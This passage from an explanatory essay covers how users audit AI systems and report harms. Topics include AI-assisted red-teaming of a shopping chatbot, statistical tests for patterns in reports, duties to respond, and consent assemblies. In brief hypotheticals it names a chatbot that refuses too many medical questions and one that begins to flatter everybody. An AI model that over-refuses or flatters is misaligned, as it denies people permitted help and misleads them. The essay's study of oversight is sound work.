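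Written reports avoid some of these problems if someone examines them before the system changes. A skip that goes straight into training affects the system even if nobody has judged it justified, whereas a person can check the complaint in a report first. However, the report has no effect unless that person acts on it.

### User-driven auditing

In a user-driven audit, ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in a system, compare what they find and try to work out what it means. Shen and colleagues (2021) called the spontaneous form "everyday algorithm auditing". Twitter users drew attention to the site's picture-cropping this way, working together to test whether it favoured white faces over Black ones and posting evidence for and against.

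To learn how people do this, DeVos and colleagues asked 23 participants to search Google Images for possible bias while thinking aloud. Participants then kept a diary for 14 days, and some later discussed the entries in groups. They submitted 160 reports about several kinds of system, covering race, gender, age, disability, religion and politics. The researchers paid $5 for each of the first six reports, so the total doesn't show how many people would report problems unprompted.

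Participants often disagreed about whether they had found a fault. One thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while many others saw too little variety. Ten said they found it hard to tell whether bias was present. The group discussions helped mainly by showing what evidence was missing. One group considering possible gender bias in YouTube's recommendations wanted to know the user's age, gender and search history, and whether personalised advertising was on. Such questions could be answered using a comparison account or YouTube's records, but not by collecting more opinions.

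Who takes part in an audit affects what it finds, because people are likely to look hardest for the harms that concern them. Twice as many women as men joined the study, although the team invited every man who completed the screening form, and none of the volunteers described themselves as very conservative. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) adds that the many users involved may have no explicit or consistent goal. This can help the search, because people look in different places, but it also means nobody can claim to speak for them all.

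Some tools let a user examine more of a system's outputs than their own. Lam and colleagues built IndieLabel to let users audit Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is. A user labels a small sample, and the tool predicts how they would label the rest using collaborative filtering, a method common in recommender systems. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lay users found the problems that experts already knew about and others that nobody had flagged. The predictions are probably least reliable for people with unusual views, who may be the most likely to spot something new.

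AI can also help users find failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to try to make a shopping chatbot fail, both with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested what to try, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With this help, the average success rate of people's attempts rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks.

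However, participants often accepted the agents' verdicts and drafts with little change. Reports written this way may reflect an AI model's criteria for harm more than users' own judgments, and an audit could miss the same faults as automated tests. People attacking a chatbot also behave differently from ordinary shoppers, so the rates don't show how often it fails in normal use.

Park and colleagues then interviewed four responsible AI practitioners, who wanted to know which parts of the system the audit had covered, whether they could reproduce each failure after a repair, and how reliable the auditing agents were. Practitioners responded better to WeAudit, an earlier tool for auditing image generators. They found its users' reports actionable and said they were interested in using them, though this does not show that the reports would lead to repairs.

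### Turning reports into a pattern

An audit usually ends while the system it covers keeps changing. Dai and colleagues propose a permanent arrangement, aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves, and acts when they show certain patterns. The people affected may include some who don't use the system themselves, such as relatives of a ChatGPT user or patients whose doctor uses an AI note-taker.

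What the reports can achieve depends on who runs the mechanism.

| Administrator | Strength | Weakness |
|--|--|--|
| The company that operates the system | Knows when each update was released and can change the system | Can ignore or hide the findings |
| An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital | Can change how its staff use the system and press the supplier for repairs | Doesn't control the system itself |
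| An outsider, such as a regulator or charity | Can bring publicity or legal pressure | Knows little beyond the reports and may run out of money |

As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many systems, so they can't show how often any one system fails. Companies can analyse conversations directly. Anthropic's Clio, for example, groups Claude conversations to reveal how people use the chatbot, but that is different from learning what users themselves consider a problem.

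Combining reports can reveal a change that no user could detect from their own conversation. Suppose a chatbot has 5,000 users in one age group, and 0.1 per cent of them normally report a wrong medicine dose in any week. The administrator therefore expects 5 reports a week. If people report independently, 15 or more would arrive by chance in only about two weeks in 10,000, so 15 reports are strong evidence that something has changed.

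An increase in reports may reflect a change in people's reporting rather than in the chatbot. Ten extra reports could come from readers of a newspaper article about wrong doses, or from ten people who had agreed to send them. The administrator would have to check some of the conversations to find out whether the chatbot had changed.

The count can also miss real faults. If a new fault affects 20 people and one in ten of them reports it, the administrator receives about 7 reports instead of the usual 5. Chance alone produces 7 or more in nearly one week in four. And if the chatbot was already giving wrong doses when the administrator measured the normal rate, reports of those doses are already included in the 5.

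Watching many groups makes false alarms more likely. An administrator who checks 100 such groups every week makes 5,200 checks a year and should expect about one false alarm. Raising the threshold from 15 to 18 reports would reduce the chance of any false alarm that year to about 3 per cent.

### Comparing groups

Administrators often don't know the normal rate of reports, but they may know who uses the system. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use this to look for groups that suffer more harm than others. Their test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users:

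over-representation = share of reports / share of users

A group that makes up 10 per cent of users and sends 17.5 per cent of reports is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. Its members may just be more likely to report harm. If the group sends at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful incident as the average, harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as common in the group as in the whole population. The 1.25 has to be an assumption, because we can't tell from reports alone how many people were harmed and didn't report it.

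The test updates its evidence after each report and raises an alarm when the evidence for a group passes a threshold. To limit false alarms, it requires stronger evidence when it monitors more groups. Dai and colleagues tried it on 2021 reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database. They replayed the reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, and monitored 29 groups defined by age and sex. Depending on its settings, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected.

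This is a good result, but the team already knew which side effect to look for. VAERS also receives mandatory reports from health professionals, who can recognise myocarditis. Most people can't diagnose a fault in a recommender so precisely.

A harder trial used real mortgage decisions and simulated reports. The data covered about 183,000 applicants whom three large American lenders had refused in 2019. The team wanted to find groups, defined by race, sex and age, whose members were unusually likely to be refused despite having manageable debts for their income. They varied who was most likely to report a refusal and how over-represented a group had to be before the test flagged it. The table shows the average number of reports needed by the version of the test that the team thought best balanced speed and reliability.

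| Applicants most likely to report | Reports needed at a factor of 1.2 | Reports needed at a factor of 1.8 |
|--|--|--|
| Those with the healthiest finances | 638 | About 16,400 |
| All equally likely | 519 | About 10,000 |
| Those with the weakest finances | 403 | About 4,600 |

The groups that this version flagged first had suffered these refusals at 1.65 to 1.98 times the average rate. A higher threshold protects against flagging a group just because it reports more often, but here it required 11 to 26 times as many reports. An administrator who knows little about who reports may therefore wait a long time for an answer.

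The comparison also cannot detect a fault that affects every group equally if all groups are equally ready to report it, because no group's share of the reports changes. For example, it could miss a chatbot that began to flatter everybody, even if the total number of reports rose sharply.

### Why an alarm corrects nothing by itself

In the example of the wrong doses, 15 reports don't change the chatbot. It will keep giving wrong doses until someone who controls it finds and fixes the cause. The company may be reluctant to withdraw a version that is popular with other users. Unless the company has a duty to respond, it can agree with the reports and still do nothing.

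Requiring companies to answer individual complaints isn't enough. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics have found worrying trends in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that has resulted from them. By contrast, the agencies that run VAERS look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and investigate them.

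Dai and colleagues use such cases to argue that combining reports is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for wider action. The contrast only partly supports this claim, because one of the agencies that run VAERS also approves vaccines, and its power over manufacturers may matter as much as its statistics.

Outsiders without such power have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla's RegretsReporter collected examples of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who don't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, which collects ride-hailing drivers' pay records, had more success. According to Dai and colleagues, its figures helped drivers organise and led directly to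 legislation. Lawmakers could act on the drivers' evidence without the companies' agreement.

An effective duty to respond would cover patterns of complaints as well as individual ones. It might require the company to investigate within a week of the fifteenth report of a fault, publish its findings, and either repair the fault or explain why not. If the company only had to reply to each complaint, it could send 15 apologies without changing the chatbot.

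The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse relevant data throughout a system's life. Frik and colleagues suggest that user feedback could help companies do this, but they found no official standards for making feedback tools easy to find or making the results they produce useful.

### Who may decide for everyone else

Even a real pattern of complaints may not be enough to decide what a system should do. Suppose that 5 per cent of users report that a chatbot refuses too many medical questions, and 1 per cent report that it answers too many. The first complaint is more common, but the smaller group may have suffered more serious harm. If the company loosens the rules in response to the 5 per cent, it also changes the answers that the 1 per cent receive.

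Dai and colleagues defend reporting partly on democratic grounds, drawing on the idea that governments need the continuing consent of the governed. Most proposals for democratic AI invite the public to help set a system's rules before release. Dai and colleagues argue that people must also be able to object to a system already in use, and that their objections must count. The comparison with government is weaker for users who can easily switch services than for a patient whose doctor uses an AI note-taker. That patient has no skip button, so oversight based on users' behaviour would leave them out.

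Being able to object does not give users authority to decide for others. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose giving some collective decisions to consent assemblies, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that have debated abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France. Their proposal mainly concerns permission to use personal data, which could include whether a company may train a model for everyone on users' ratings and conversations.

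A regulator or company would ask for a decision about one purpose, such as training image generators on users' photographs. A neutral body, perhaps the national data protection authority, would choose the members. Organisers of existing assemblies invite roughly 10,000 to 30,000 randomly chosen people, then draw 30 to 200 members by lottery from those who accept, so that the assembly resembles the population. Kyi and colleagues would also balance the membership by attitude to privacy.

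Members would question the company and independent experts, deliberate with a facilitator, and then accept the proposal, reject it or accept it with conditions. The assembly would forward only recommendations with at least 75 per cent support. New members would reconsider the decision when the technology or the law changed, and individuals could opt out.

Kyi and colleagues have not tested a consent assembly. They illustrate the idea with two invented cases, one of which ends with the assembly refusing to let a start-up train on people's old photographs. These cases can show that the procedure is coherent, but not that real people would agree or that companies would comply. There is some evidence from political assemblies. In one study they cite, more than 90 per cent of members supported three-quarters of the proposed policies. But this doesn't show that people outside the assembly accepted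 the results, and the members had all been willing to give up their time.

Random selection gives heavy users no extra votes and can include people who don't use the system. It represents small minorities less reliably. In a simple random draw of 100 people, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population has a 37 per cent chance of getting no seat. Kyi and colleagues therefore suggest separate assemblies for groups with particular needs, whose decisions would apply to those groups. Separate decisions may work for data collection, but they are harder to apply when everyone uses the same model. Opting out has a similar limit, because someone who keeps their own data out of training may still receive answers shaped by other people's data.

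The 75 per cent rule also gives power to whoever sets the default. If 60 per cent of members want to allow a use of data and 40 per cent want to forbid it, neither side reaches the threshold. The company can go ahead if the law permits the use until an assembly objects, but not if the law requires consent first.

Assemblies are also too slow to check every update. A large citizens' assembly meets for about 20 days, while Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. An assembly could instead set lasting rules, such as which signals a company may use for training and how many reports require it to suspend an update. A law would still have to make those rules binding. Governments can often reject an assembly's recommendations. Kyi and colleagues ask regulators and companies that reject recommendations to explain why and to consider holding another assembly.
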